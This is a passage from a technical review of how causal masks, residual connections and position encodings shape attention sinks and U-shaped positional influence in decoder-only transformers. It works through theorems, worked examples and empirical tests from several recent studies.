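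By that study's classification, between 52% and 81% of all heads in the models attended to the beginning-of-sequence token. The heads responsible for particular abilities were in the same middle layers as the sinks. The study attributes this partly to how common sinks are, since when most heads are sinks, almost any other head will be near some. Head size may also affect comparisons between models. In training runs reported in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), sinks became stronger when a fixed total attention capacity was divided among fewer, larger heads.

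The rule about the lowest layers has exceptions. Guo and colleagues found sinks in many heads of the very first layer of Llama 3.1-8B. They used the same pair of short sentences, and some of these heads might not show sinks on a longer text. But in head 31, the clearest case, the queries were nearly orthogonal to the keys of every token except the start marker, so the marker would stand out at any length. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) reports that the recent model Qwen3.6 has no single persistent layer where sinks form.

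*On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) also found sinks in the middle of long reasoning traces from models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, for example at positions 1,120 and 2,768 of one trace. These sinks appear only in the middle layers, whereas the sink at the first token lasts through most of the network. They begin at different layers and last for different numbers of layers. Small base models have few or none, and the sinks became more prominent in Qwen2 models after further training on mathematical text. In layers where they occur, a U shape describes the attention weights poorly.

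### Recency and primacy, layer by layer

None of these measurements shows how much each position contributes to the model's prediction. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured this with a method called layer conductance. It begins with an input in which every token's vector is zero and gradually scales the vectors up to their real values. At each step, it records how much the hidden state at one position and layer changes, and multiplies that by how sensitive the next-token score is to such a change. The total over all steps is the conductance of position *s* at layer *ℓ*:

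$$C_\ell(s) = \sum_{d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{\ell,s,d}}{\partial a} \, da,$$

where *f* is the next-token score before the softmax, *h* is the hidden state, *d* runs over its entries and *a* is the scaling factor. Rahimi and colleagues then rescaled the values so that they sum to 1 across the positions.

To separate position from content, they moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so each word appeared once in every position, and they averaged over several hundred words. They used eight texts (two spoken stories, three Wikipedia articles and three scientific abstracts) and a scrambled copy of one story. The four models were GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-2.7B, which use learned absolute positions, and Phi-2 and Llama-3-8B, which use RoPE.

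In all four models, attention to the most recent words grew steadily with depth. In early layers, the last two of the ten words received about 0.3 to 0.4 of the attention, compared with 0.2 if it were spread evenly. By the final layer, nearly all attention was on the last token before the prediction. The first two words had their largest share in the early layers, where it exceeded 0.25 in Llama-3 and GPT-Neo. In Phi-2, their share was low throughout.

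The profiles for different texts, including the scrambled one, correlated above 0.99. This is good evidence that the overall shape does not depend on the subject or on grammatical word order. It is weaker evidence about the finer details, because two ten-point profiles that share a tall peak at the end will correlate strongly even if they differ elsewhere. With 50-word windows, the pattern was the same and the middle was even lower, but this check covered only three of the models and two stories.

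These results are compatible with the theory that early tokens gain influence with depth, because the two describe different things. The theory calculates how much each input token has contributed to the last token's hidden state at a given layer, whereas conductance measures how much each position's hidden state at that layer still affects the output. The model computes its prediction from the last position's final hidden state, so no other position can affect the output in the final layer.

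The example with four tokens, two layers, equal scores and residual connections shows both effects. The table gives the share of the final result that depends on each position's state at each stage, calculated by rollout.

| State at each position | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer one | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| After layer one | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
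| After layer two | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Down the table, the last position's share rises from 0.39 to 1 and the first position's falls from 0.26 to 0, as in the study by Rahimi and colleagues. Yet no head in this network prefers any position. Over the same two layers, the first token's contribution to the last token's state grows from 0.125 after layer one to 0.26 after layer two, as the theory predicts. Attention has copied information from the first token into the last position, and conductance includes that information in the last position's share.

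Much of the rise in recency therefore follows from the design of decoder-only models and is weak evidence of a learned preference. Differences that the design does not force are more informative. For example, Phi-2 and Llama-3 both use RoPE but have quite different primacy. Rahimi and colleagues also found that function words such as "the" and "of" had a larger share than content words near the end of the window and a smaller share near the beginning. With ten-word windows, this difference held through most layers in all four models, but with 50-word windows it was significant only in the early layers.

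## Theory of the causal mask: why early tokens gain influence with depth

With equal attention scores, the first of four tokens supplied about half of what the last token contained after two layers. Wu and colleagues proved more generally that, in a decoder made only of attention layers, the first token's share of the influence on every other token approaches 1 as layers are added, for any text and almost any attention weights.

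### Paths through the mask

Wu and colleagues treat the tokens of a prompt as points in a graph and draw an arrow from token *j* to token *i* whenever *i* may attend to *j*. Under the causal mask, each token has an arrow to itself and every later token. Information follows a path through this graph, moving along one arrow per layer. On the path 1 → 2 → 4, for example, token 2 attends to token 1 in layer one, and token 4 attends to token 2 in layer two.

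A path's contribution is the product of the attention weights along it. The cumulative influence of *j* on *i* is the sum of the contributions of all paths from *j* to *i*, the same number that attention rollout produces. Abnar and Zuidema calculated it for particular texts, and Wu and colleagues study what must be true of it for every text.

Early tokens have more paths to the end of the prompt than late tokens. Over two layers, tokens 1 to 4 have 4, 3, 2 and 1 paths to token 4, and over six layers they have 56, 21, 6 and 1. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks*, calls the shortage of paths for late tokens the runway problem.

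Wu and colleagues call a token a center node if every token in the prompt can be reached from it by following arrows. Under the causal mask, only the first token is a center node, because no arrow leads from a later token to an earlier one.

### Four tokens, layer by layer

The number of paths does not settle how much influence a token has, because paths carry different weights. In the four-token example with equal scores, token 1 can reach token 4 over two layers by way of any of the four tokens. Adding up those paths gives the 0.52 found earlier:

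$$\tfrac14\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)=\tfrac{25}{48}\approx 0.52.$$

Token 2 cannot go by way of token 1, so it loses the largest term in the sum. Tokens 3 and 4 lose more:

$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)\approx 0.27, \qquad \tfrac14\left(\tfrac13+\tfrac14\right)\approx 0.15, \qquad \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac14\approx 0.06.$$

Adding another layer at the bottom of the stack divides each token's share among the tokens it attends to. Token 1 keeps its 0.52 and gains half of token 2's share, a third of token 3's and a quarter of token 4's, for a total of 0.72.

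| Layers | Influence of token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Weight token 4 gives token 1 in each layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.25 |

Chowdhury gives an exact formula for this case. For the first of four tokens after *H* layers, it reduces to

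$$1-\frac{3}{2^H}+\frac{3}{3^H}-\frac{1}{4^H}.$$

The term 3/2<sup>*H*</sup> soon dominates the others, so each additional layer roughly halves the combined influence of the tokens after the first. With *N* tokens, the corresponding term is (*N* − 1)/2<sup>*H*</sup>. In a prompt of 2,048 tokens, 28 layers of equal attention would leave all tokens after the first with less than 0.001% of the influence combined.

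The effect reaches beyond the first token. For very long prompts, Chowdhury treats position as a fraction *x* of the prompt's length and finds that the density of influence at *x* is

$$\rho_H(x)=\frac{1}{(H-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{H-1}.$$

With one layer, influence is spread evenly across the prompt, so the first tenth of the prompt has 10% of it. That share rises to 33% after two layers, 60% after three and 80% after four.

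### Theorem 4.1 and its proof

Real attention weights are far from equal and depend on the text. Theorem 4.1 of Wu and colleagues allows for such weights in a network with one head per layer and no position encoding, feed-forward steps, layer normalisation or residual connections. They assume that the query and key matrices of all layers can stretch a vector by no more than some fixed factor. They also assume that the product of the value matrices stays bounded however many layers there are, so hidden states cannot grow without limit.

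Let $P^{(t)}_{i,j}$ be the influence of input token *j* on token *i* at layer *t*, counting layers from zero. Then for every token *i* in a prompt of *N* tokens,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}P^{(t)}_{i,1}=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P^{(t)}_{i,j}\le C\,\big(1-(j-1)\epsilon\big)^t \quad\text{for } 1<j\le i,$$

where *C* and ε are constants between 0 and 1, and *N*ε is less than 1.

The proof can be understood as a random walk down through the layers. The walk starts at the last token in the top layer. At each step, it moves to a token in the layer below, chosen at random with probabilities equal to the current token's attention weights. The probability that the walk ends at input token *j* equals the influence of *j*. The mask prevents the walk from moving to a later token, and the first token attends only to itself, so a walk that reaches the first token stays there.

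Under these assumptions, the walk eventually reaches the first token. If queries and keys have limited length, the attention scores are bounded, so every softmax weight is at least some positive ε. To end at a later token *j*, the walk must avoid the *j* − 1 tokens before it in every layer. Those tokens have a combined weight of at least (*j* − 1)ε, so each layer multiplies the walk's chance of avoiding them by at most 1 − (*j* − 1)ε.

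This proof is sound for infinitely deep networks, but its bound is of very little use for networks of ordinary depth. The last token's weights add up to 1, so the smallest cannot exceed 1/*N*. For a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the bound on the second token's influence therefore falls by at most one part in 2,048 per layer, and after 80 layers it still allows an influence of 0.96. The speed of the collapse depends on the weights the network actually uses. If every token gave 99% of its attention to itself, the last token would still keep about 72% of the influence on its own state after 32 layers.

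Herasimchyk and colleagues prove a result that is more useful at realistic depths. For every *k*, adding a layer never reduces the total influence of the first *k* tokens on the last token. In the four-token example, the first two tokens together have 0.50, 0.79 and 0.92 of the influence after one, two and three layers. The result holds for the total but not for each token, because a single early token's influence can rise and then fall, as token 2's does from 0.25 to 0.27 to 0.20.

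Their proof assumes that a later token never gives the first *k* tokens a larger share of its attention than an earlier token does. Equal weights satisfy this condition. For example, token 3 gives two thirds of its attention to the first two tokens, and token 4 gives half. Herasimchyk and colleagues checked the condition in trained models, using weights averaged over heads and many texts. It failed in about 0.42% of comparisons for models with RoPE, and in at most one in a million for models with ALiBi. Single heads can easily break it, for instance when a retrieval head attends to the middle of the prompt from one token and to the beginning from a later one. But the overall drift depends on the averages.

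### Sliding windows and prefixes

Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to two other masks. With a sliding window of width *w*, each token can attend only to itself and the *w* − 1 tokens before it, so information from the first token needs several layers to reach the end of a long prompt. Theorem 4.2 shows that the first token's influence still tends to 1 for any window of at least two tokens, although the guaranteed rate is slower for narrow windows. The proof groups the layers into blocks just deep enough for information to cross the prompt. Each block then behaves like one layer with the ordinary causal mask and a much smaller minimum weight.

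Suppose a prompt has four tokens, and each token after the first divides its attention equally between itself and its predecessor. After three layers, the four tokens' influences on the last token are 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, in order, so the middle two matter most. The first token's share rises to 0.66 after six layers and 0.98 after twelve.

With a prefix mask, the first *K* tokens can all attend to one another, and every later token can attend to all of them. Theorem 4.3 shows that influence collapses onto these *K* tokens as a group, and that each keeps a share above a fixed positive minimum. Treating the prefix as a single token reduces the first part to Theorem 4.1. For the second part, Wu and colleagues find that the ratio between two prefix tokens' influences depends on the weights in the bottom layer, none of which is zero.

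These results match where Gu and colleagues found attention sinks in small models they trained. With a sliding window, the sink was at the first token of the whole text, and typically not at the earliest token in each query's window. They saw the same pattern in Mistral-7B. With a five-token prefix, the sink spread over the prefix tokens. The sliding-window result is more informative because it counts against the simple idea that a query puts spare attention on the earliest token it can see.

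The match is incomplete. Gu and colleagues also found that small windows prevented sinks from forming at all, whereas Theorem 4.2 predicts collapse for every window, but at greater depth when the window is small. The models' depth could explain this difference, because a window of five tokens needs 16 layers to carry information across 64 tokens, and their models had ten.

### Large influence without a large weight

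Both theorems concern cumulative influence, while a sink is a large attention weight within a layer. Wu and colleagues write that sinks arise naturally from the graph, and Chowdhury goes further, calling the concentration of influence the true origin of sinks. The mathematics does not support this step from influence to attention weights. In the table, token 4 gives token 1 a weight of 0.25 in every layer, even when token 1 has 96% of the influence. In a network with 28 layers of equal attention and a 64-token prompt, the first token would have practically all of the influence, but the sink rate at the usual threshold of 0.3 would be zero.

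Attention weight and influence differ even more with a sliding window. A token beyond the first window gives the first token zero weight in every layer, yet the first token's influence on it still tends to 1 as depth increases.

In the limit, the theory predicts that sinks disappear. As every token's context collapses onto the first token, all the hidden states become the same vector, an effect Lee calls rank collapse. Identical hidden states have identical keys, so each query's scores are all equal and its attention is spread evenly. Trained models behave similarly when the hidden states are identical for another reason. Gu and colleagues gave Mistral-7B sequences of one repeated token, which get the same hidden state at every position, and the first-token sink rate was 0, compared with 97% on ordinary text.

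The mask may still help cause sinks in another way. Lee argues that the first token, which every query can attend to and no other token can change, is a convenient place for a model to put attention it doesn't need. Because this explanation depends on what training would favour rather than on influence building up over layers, a theorem about arbitrary weights cannot establish it.

### The missing collapse

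If the theorem described real networks well, the input tokens after the first would have almost no effect on the predictions of a deep model, and the last token would have the least. With equal attention, the last token's influence on the prediction is 1/*N*<sup>*H*</sup> for *N* tokens and *H* layers, which is already one in a million for 100 tokens and three layers. Such a network could not predict the next word well.

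Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the prediction with gradient measurements in ten trained models on prompts of 256 tokens. They used the normalised Wasserstein distance, the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted profile into the measured one, as a fraction of the prompt's length. For rollout with attention alone, this distance averaged 0.62 over 30 combinations of model and dataset. Since that rollout puts nearly all the influence on the first token, the measured influence is centred about 62% of the way through the prompt.

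Part of the gap could come from the method. Rahimi and colleagues object that rollout traces how attention routes information and does not measure a token's effect on the prediction. For example, a path's weight ignores the length of the value vectors that travel along it. Leaving out this length does not seem to be the main problem, because the distances for attention alone were still between 0.58 and 0.63 when Herasimchyk and colleagues included the value vectors for the five models with RoPE. The average over all 30 combinations fell to 0.09 when they added the residual path, which Wu and colleagues had left for future work.

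### Does softmax have to avoid zero?

The proof of Theorem 4.1 fails if an attention weight can be exactly zero, because a zero weight removes an arrow from the graph, and with enough arrows gone, the first token might no longer reach every other token. Softmax prevents this by giving every unmasked token a positive weight. Wu and colleagues see support for their account in experiments where sinks weakened after researchers replaced softmax with ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero.

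Other results from Gu and colleagues make that support look weaker. They trained small models with a sigmoid in place of the exponential, which also gives every allowed token a positive weight. The sink rate was 0.44% when the weights did not have to sum to 1 and 30.24% when they were rescaled to sum to 1, compared with 18.18% for softmax. Neither sigmoid model was missing an arrow, so the difference between them must come from requiring the weights to sum to 1.

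This does not contradict the theorem, which requires both properties and concerns influence. But unless the ReLU weights still summed to 1, the ReLU experiments are poor evidence for the graph explanation of sinks. A fairer test would use an attention rule whose weights always sum to 1 but can be exactly zero.

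## Theory of residual connections: why the last token keeps its influence

With attention alone, the first token of a prompt has nearly all the influence on a deep network's prediction. In trained models, measured influence lies much later in the prompt. The residual connection explains most of this difference. It can carry the last token's content to the top of the network without mixing in content from other tokens. Content from any other token has to pass through attention at least once to reach the last position.

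### Four tokens with a residual path

In the four-token example with equal scores, suppose each layer takes half of a token's new state from its old state and half from attention. Over two layers, a quarter of the last token's final state comes through paths that skip attention in both layers, half through paths that use it once, and a quarter through paths that use it twice.

| Paths over two layers | Weight | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
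|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip attention twice | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Use attention once | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Use attention twice | 1/4 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Total influence | 1 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |

The total multiplies each row by its weight and adds the results. For the first and last tokens, this gives

$$\tfrac12(0.25)+\tfrac14(0.52)\approx 0.26, \qquad \tfrac14(1)+\tfrac12(0.25)+\tfrac14(0.06)\approx 0.39.$$

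Token 4 has the most influence because all the content that skips attention comes from it. Token 1 has more influence than tokens 2 and 3 because the paths that use attention twice give it more weight. With more layers, more of the total weight goes to paths that use attention many times, and the U-shaped distribution of influence tilts towards the beginning.

| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
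|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

By the fifth layer the U shape is gone, and influence falls all the way from the first token to the last. The residual path therefore slows the collapse onto the first token but does not prevent it. The U shape lasts longer in longer prompts. With the same equal attention and half-and-half mixing, the last of 256 tokens would have more influence than the token before it for 256 layers, although its share would be tiny long before then.

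### A formula for long prompts

Chowdhury solves this model exactly for any prompt length, depth and mixing weight, which is the share α of each new state that comes from attention. For very long prompts, with position *x* again running from 0 to 1, the density of influence after *H* layers is

$$\rho_H(x)=(1-\alpha)^H\,\delta(1-x)+\sum_{r=1}^{H}\binom{H}{r}\alpha^r(1-\alpha)^{H-r}\,\frac{1}{(r-1)!}\left(\ln\frac1x\right)^{r-1}.$$

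The first term is the content that skips attention in every layer, and δ(1 − *x*) stands for a spike at the last token. Each term in the sum is the weight of the paths that use attention in exactly *r* layers, multiplied by the density that *r* layers of pure attention would produce. With two layers and α = 1/2, the formula reduces to

$$\rho_2(x)=\tfrac14\,\delta(1-x)+\tfrac12+\tfrac14\ln\frac1x.$$

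The last token has a quarter of the influence. Over the rest of the prompt, the density of influence is 1.65 one hundredth of the way in, 0.67 in the middle and 0.50 just before the end. An even spread would give a density of 1 everywhere. The logarithm makes the density rise without limit towards the first token, but slowly.

In the formula, influence is lowest just before the last token and rises only at the last token itself. Herasimchyk and colleagues point out that in trained models, many recent tokens have raised influence. The formula therefore explains why the last token is special, but not why the tokens just before it also have raised influence.

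The size of the spike also depends heavily on α. Chowdhury describes it as staying of constant order at any depth, but the formula gives (1 − α)<sup>*H*</sup>, which shrinks with depth. With 24 layers, that is 0.29 if α is 0.05, and about 0.00000006 if α is 0.5. A deep network therefore keeps a large spike only if attention contributes a small part of each layer's output.

### Gradients in untrained and trained networks

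Chowdhury tested the formula on Qwen2-0.5B, a 24-layer model, with random weights and a 2,048-token input. For each input token, Chowdhury measured the gradient of the summed next-token scores with respect to that token's vector. The profile was U-shaped, with a long decline from the beginning and a spike at the last token. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the measurements. GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, with 12 and 24 layers, also had U-shaped profiles before training.

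A rank correlation over 2,048 positions is strong evidence for the long decline but almost none for the spike at the last token. A formula that ranked the last token lowest instead of highest, with every other token in the right order, would still reach 0.997. The plotted gradients are better evidence for the spike.

Removing RoPE from the untrained Qwen2 left the profile almost unchanged, again with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is because random queries and keys are equally likely to point in any direction, so rotating them doesn't change how their dot products are distributed. This argument doesn't cover GPT-2's position vectors, for which the only evidence is the measured profile. Neither result shows that position encoding is unimportant in a trained model, whose queries and keys are no longer random.

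The pretrained Qwen2-0.5B also had a U-shaped profile when averaged over 200 sequences from NaturalQuestions. Training increased the ratio between the profile's highest and lowest points from about 100 to about 1,000, and widened the rise at the end from one token to the last 10 to 15% of the prompt, or roughly 200 to 300 tokens. The U shape's survival is consistent with Chowdhury's account, but much of the trained shape comes from something other than the mask and the residual path.

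The trained profile also had narrow spikes. To find out what caused them, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from different documents with no separators between them. The pretrained model's profile spiked at the joins, every 300 tokens, while the untrained model's profile stayed smooth. The trained network had learned to give extra influence to places where the text changes abruptly.

In a short training run on a freshly initialised copy, the spikes appeared within about 50 steps. Over 100 steps the U shape remained, and its middle fell relative to the last token. The run used one text at a time from a pool of 50, so it is weak evidence about anything beyond the very start of training.

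### Near-uniform attention before training

Chowdhury argues that the network's geometry necessarily creates attention sinks before the network learns to use them in training. That can be true if sinks are defined by cumulative influence, but not if they are defined by attention weights, which are nearly equal in an untrained network.

Training experiments also suggest that the large weights are learned. Gu and colleagues found that sinks disappeared when they trained small models on less data, with the same number of training steps and the same batch size. The mask, depth and residual connections were identical, so these cannot be enough to produce a sink. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked a model through training and found that attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers. In a second model, which had a learned gate on the attention output,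 that attention stayed much lower throughout.

The untrained network might still favour sinks in another way. With equal scores, the attention output at position *i* is an average of *i* value vectors. If those vectors are independent, the average has only 1/*i* of the variance of a single vector, so the first token's output varies the most. In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) report that a difference in variance between positions is causally linked to sinks, and they regard sinks as a statistical by-product of the design, not a learned strategy. This early difference could distinguish the first token in a way that training then exploits. But the dependence on the amount of data suggests that learning contributes more than the word "by-product" implies.

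### Three forces and a mixing weight for each layer

The size of the spike in Chowdhury's formula depends heavily on the mixing weight, which need not be the same in every layer of a trained network. Herasimchyk and colleagues give each layer *t* its own weight λ<sub>*t*</sub>, so that a token's new state takes a share λ<sub>*t*</sub> from attention and 1 − λ<sub>*t*</sub> from its old state. They prove how three features of the network shift influence along the prompt.

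The causal mask moves influence towards the beginning of the prompt as layers accumulate. A stronger residual path, meaning a smaller λ<sub>*t*</sub>, moves it towards the end. Any position encoding that adds a bonus to each attention score, and never gives an earlier token a larger bonus than a later one, also moves it towards the end. ALiBi meets this condition, but RoPE adds no such bonus, so the result for position encodings doesn't cover it. The proofs again assume that the attention of later tokens is never more concentrated towards the beginning than that of earlier ones.

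The residual result follows from the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Moving weight from attention to the token's old state can therefore only shift influence toward later positions. The assumption about attention ensures that the other layers don't reverse this shift. The effect is large in the two-layer example with four tokens.

| Mixing weight in both layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
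|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no residual path) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 1/2 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 1/4 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.66 |

To find the weight in a trained model, Herasimchyk and colleagues compare the sizes of the vectors in each layer. If *X* is the old state, *A* the attention output and *X* + *A* the new state, then

$$\lambda=\frac{\|A\|+\|X+A\|-\|X\|}{2\,\|X+A\|}.$$

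This calculation averages two measures of attention's contribution, the length of *A* itself and the length that *A* adds to *X*. Suppose *X* has length 10 and *A* has length 2. If they point the same way, the new state has length 12 and λ is 0.17. If they are at right angles, λ is 0.11. If they point in opposite directions, the new state has length 8 and λ is 0. The calculation uses only the model's ordinary forward pass, not the gradients that the theory is supposed to predict.

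### The test on ten models

The ten models ranged from 3 billion to 176 billion parameters. Five use ALiBi (two versions of BLOOM, two of MPT and one of Falcon), and five use RoPE (three versions of Qwen2.5, one of Qwen3 and one of SmolLM3). Herasimchyk and colleagues ran each model on 256-token prompts from three collections of text. For each of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, they compared three predicted profiles with measured gradient influence.

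| Rule for the mixing weight | Mean distance to measured influence |
|---|---|
| 1 in every layer (attention only) | 0.62 |
| 1/2 in every layer | 0.60 |
| Measured separately in each layer | 0.09 |

These are normalised Wasserstein distances, as before. The measured weights gave the closest match in all 30 combinations.

A fixed weight of one half gives a poor result here, though it produced a U in the four-token example, because these models are much deeper. Even the shallowest of the ten has 28 layers, so content that skips attention in every layer has a weight of (1/2)<sup>28</sup>, or about four in a billion. Attention rollout usually uses a weight of one half, so rollouts of deep models that follow this convention will tend to exaggerate the influence of the earliest tokens.

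The test means different things for ALiBi and RoPE models. For ALiBi, the researchers set the content-dependent part of each score to zero, leaving only the mask and the distance penalty. The agreement, with a mean distance of about 0.09, is good evidence that position bias in cumulative influence can arise without any contribution from the tokens' content. They couldn't do this with RoPE, because removing the queries and keys would also remove the rotation. For those models they used measured attention contributions, including the value vectors, averaged over many texts. The mean distance was similar, at about 0.10, but the prediction already included any positional biases the model had learned.

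Chowdhury objects that the approach is partly circular because the mixing weights come from trained models. This is a fair objection to using the approach to explain where the bias comes from. The test shows that the mask, the position encoding and the measured weights together reproduce the influence profile, but it doesn't show why training produces weights small enough to preserve the last tokens' influence.

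There are also two reasons not to read too much into the figure of 0.09. First, the distance measures where influence lies overall and barely reflects the shape of the profile. A flat profile is only 0.25 away from one that gives half the influence to the first token and half to the last. The plotted predictions do show a U, but the distance does not test for it. Second, the result depends on the formula for the mixing weight. With a simpler formula, which divides the length of *A* by the combined lengths of *X* and *A*, the mean distance on one of the three collections was 0.24, compared with 0.10 for the main formula. The simpler formula did better for three of the ALiBi models and much worse for every RoPE model.

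The prediction also did well in other checks. When Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced gradients with a test that blanks out one token at a time, the mean distance between prediction and measurement was 0.10. The two measures of influence differed from each other by 0.06, so the prediction is not much further from either measure than they are from each other. On Wikipedia prompts of 2,048 tokens, predictions using measured weights had distances between 0.04 and 0.16. Fixed half-and-half mixing gave similar distances for two of the smaller ALiBi models (0.15 against 0.14 for BLOOM with 7 billion parameters), but was far off for the deeper models.

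Another experiment changed the balance between attention and the residual path directly, by multiplying the output of every attention step by 0.8 or 1.2 in six models and leaving the residual path alone. The theory predicted that weaker attention would move influence from the first 26 tokens to the last 26, and that stronger attention would do the reverse. All 24 measured changes in influence had the predicted sign, though four were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were less accurate. With attention at 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, the theory predicted a gain of 5.3 percentage points for the last 26 tokens, and the measured gain was 2.2. The prediction assumes that the attention weights stay fixed, but in the real network they respond to the change. This is the most direct evidence that the strength of the residual path causes some of the recency in trained models, because the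 experiment altered that strength and measured the result.

### When influence collapses

Herasimchyk and colleagues extend the collapse theorem of Wu and colleagues to networks with residual connections. They find two possible outcomes, depending on the total mixing, which is the sum of the weights λ<sub>*t*</sub> over all layers. Like Wu and colleagues, they assume that queries and keys have limited size, and they also assume this of the value matrices and any position bonus.

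- If the total mixing grows without limit as layers are added, the first token's influence on every token tends to 1.
- If the total stays finite, every token keeps some influence on its own state at any depth.

In the four-token example, the last token's share of its own state after many layers is the product of 1 − ¾λ<sub>*t*</sub> over the layers. If λ<sub>*t*</sub> = 1/2 in every layer, each layer multiplies the share by 5/8, so it tends to zero. If the values of λ<sub>*t*</sub> are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to 1, and the share never falls below about 0.42.

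A residual connection does not by itself prevent collapse. Any fixed positive weight, however small, eventually leads to collapse, including in Chowdhury's model. For the last token to survive at any depth, the attention steps must contribute less and less in deeper layers. Every real network has a finite number of layers, so its total mixing is finite and the theorem can't be used to tell whether a particular model has collapsed. It shows that total mixing, not the number of layers, determines how far the collapse has gone. Herasimchyk and colleagues do not claim that the weights in real models follow a pattern with a finite sum.

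### Masks and residual paths that give no U

The three forces describe which way influence moves, so a push towards each end doesn't guarantee that the middle tokens have the least influence. Herasimchyk and colleagues give an example with three tokens, in which token 2 gives 99% of its attention to itself and token 3 gives 98% of its attention to token 2. With a total mixing of 2, spread over many thin layers, tokens 1, 2 and 3 have influences of 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14 on the last token. The middle token has the most influence even though the attention weights obey the mask and satisfy every assumption behind the three results.

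Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, make the point more generally. They define influence at a position as the average squared length of the gradient there, and divide the gradient into three parts: what the residual path carries, what attention carries back from later positions, and what stays within one position. They then build small networks as counterexamples to each step of the usual explanation.

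In a network with a causal mask but value matrices of zero, attention passes nothing on. If the loss, the error that training reduces, depends equally on all positions, they all have equal influence, so the mask alone doesn't favor early tokens. In a network with only the residual path, each position's influence exactly matches its weight in the loss, so equal weights again give equal influence. The preference for the last token comes from reading the answer there, and the residual path only preserves it.

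In another example, the residual path and attention both contribute, and each favours the two ends. The residual path contributes 1, ½ and 1 at the beginning, middle and end, and attention contributes −1, ½ and −1. Squaring each separately gives 1, ¼ and 1, which is U-shaped. Adding them before squaring gives 0, 1 and 0, because the contributions cancel at the ends and reinforce each other in the middle.

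These networks are deliberately artificial, since no useful model has value matrices of zero. They show that a proof needs more assumptions, not that trained models often lack U-shaped influence. Huan and Yuan give sufficient conditions for the U. Attention's contribution at the beginning and the residual path's contribution at the end must each exceed everything that reaches the middle, plus the most that cancellation could remove. They have not checked these conditions in a trained model. Their own simulation uses 48 positions, equal attention and 12 layers, with most of the loss on the final token. Average influence is 3.2 in the first fifth of the prompt, 0.14 in the middle and 1.3 in the last fifth, where 1 would mean that influence was spread evenly.

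Herasimchyk and colleagues give a simpler condition for a network that uses the same attention weights in every layer. The first and last tokens each have more influence than the average middle token if the last token gives the first more than an even share of the attention it gives to other tokens, and the total mixing stays below a limit. If the first of 256 tokens receives half of that attention, the limit is about 6. An attention sink can therefore help produce a U-shaped pattern of cumulative influence, which is the reverse of the order that Chowdhury proposes. This effect is probably smaller in practice because the first token's value vector tends to be short.

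The two earlier papers need different corrections. Herasimchyk and colleagues already say that their three forces don't guarantee a U shape, so the counterexamples barely weaken their theory. But rollout adds up positive shares and can't represent contributions that cancel, so its success on ten models may not carry over to others.

Chowdhury's claim that the U is a structural inevitability of deep decoder-only models is too strong. The result covers a random network with nearly equal attention whose output is the prediction at the last token. The condition on the output holds whenever a model answers a prompt, but not in pretraining, where the loss averages over the predictions at all positions and every token is the last one for some prediction. Chowdhury argues that training fails to raise the middle of the U because tokens there receive weaker gradients, so the network learns to use them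 more slowly. But in pretraining, a token in the middle of a text receives strong gradients from its own prediction as well as weak ones from the prediction at the end. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so whatever it learns from tokens near the end of one text applies to the middle of the next.

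## Position encodings, layer normalisation and the preference for nearby tokens

The residual path explains why the last token keeps its influence, but not why the tokens just before it also have raised influence. For that, attention has to favour recent tokens over earlier ones in at least some layers. This preference can come from the position encoding or from training. The causal mask and layer normalisation together also produce a mild version of it in a network with no learned parameters.

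### ALiBi's penalty in one layer

ALiBi subtracts *mx* from the score of a token *x* places back, where *m* is the head's slope. Because softmax exponentiates scores, this subtraction multiplies the token's weight by $e^{-mx}$. If the content of every token gave the same score, the weight at distance *x* in a long prompt would be

$$\alpha(x) = (1-e^{-m})\,e^{-mx},$$

because the factors $e^{-mx}$ for all distances add up to $1/(1-e^{-m})$. With the steepest slope, 1/2, a query gives 39% of its attention to its own token and 24% to the one before, and the weight halves every 1.4 tokens. With the shallowest slope, 1/256, its own token gets 0.4%, and the weight halves only every 177 tokens.

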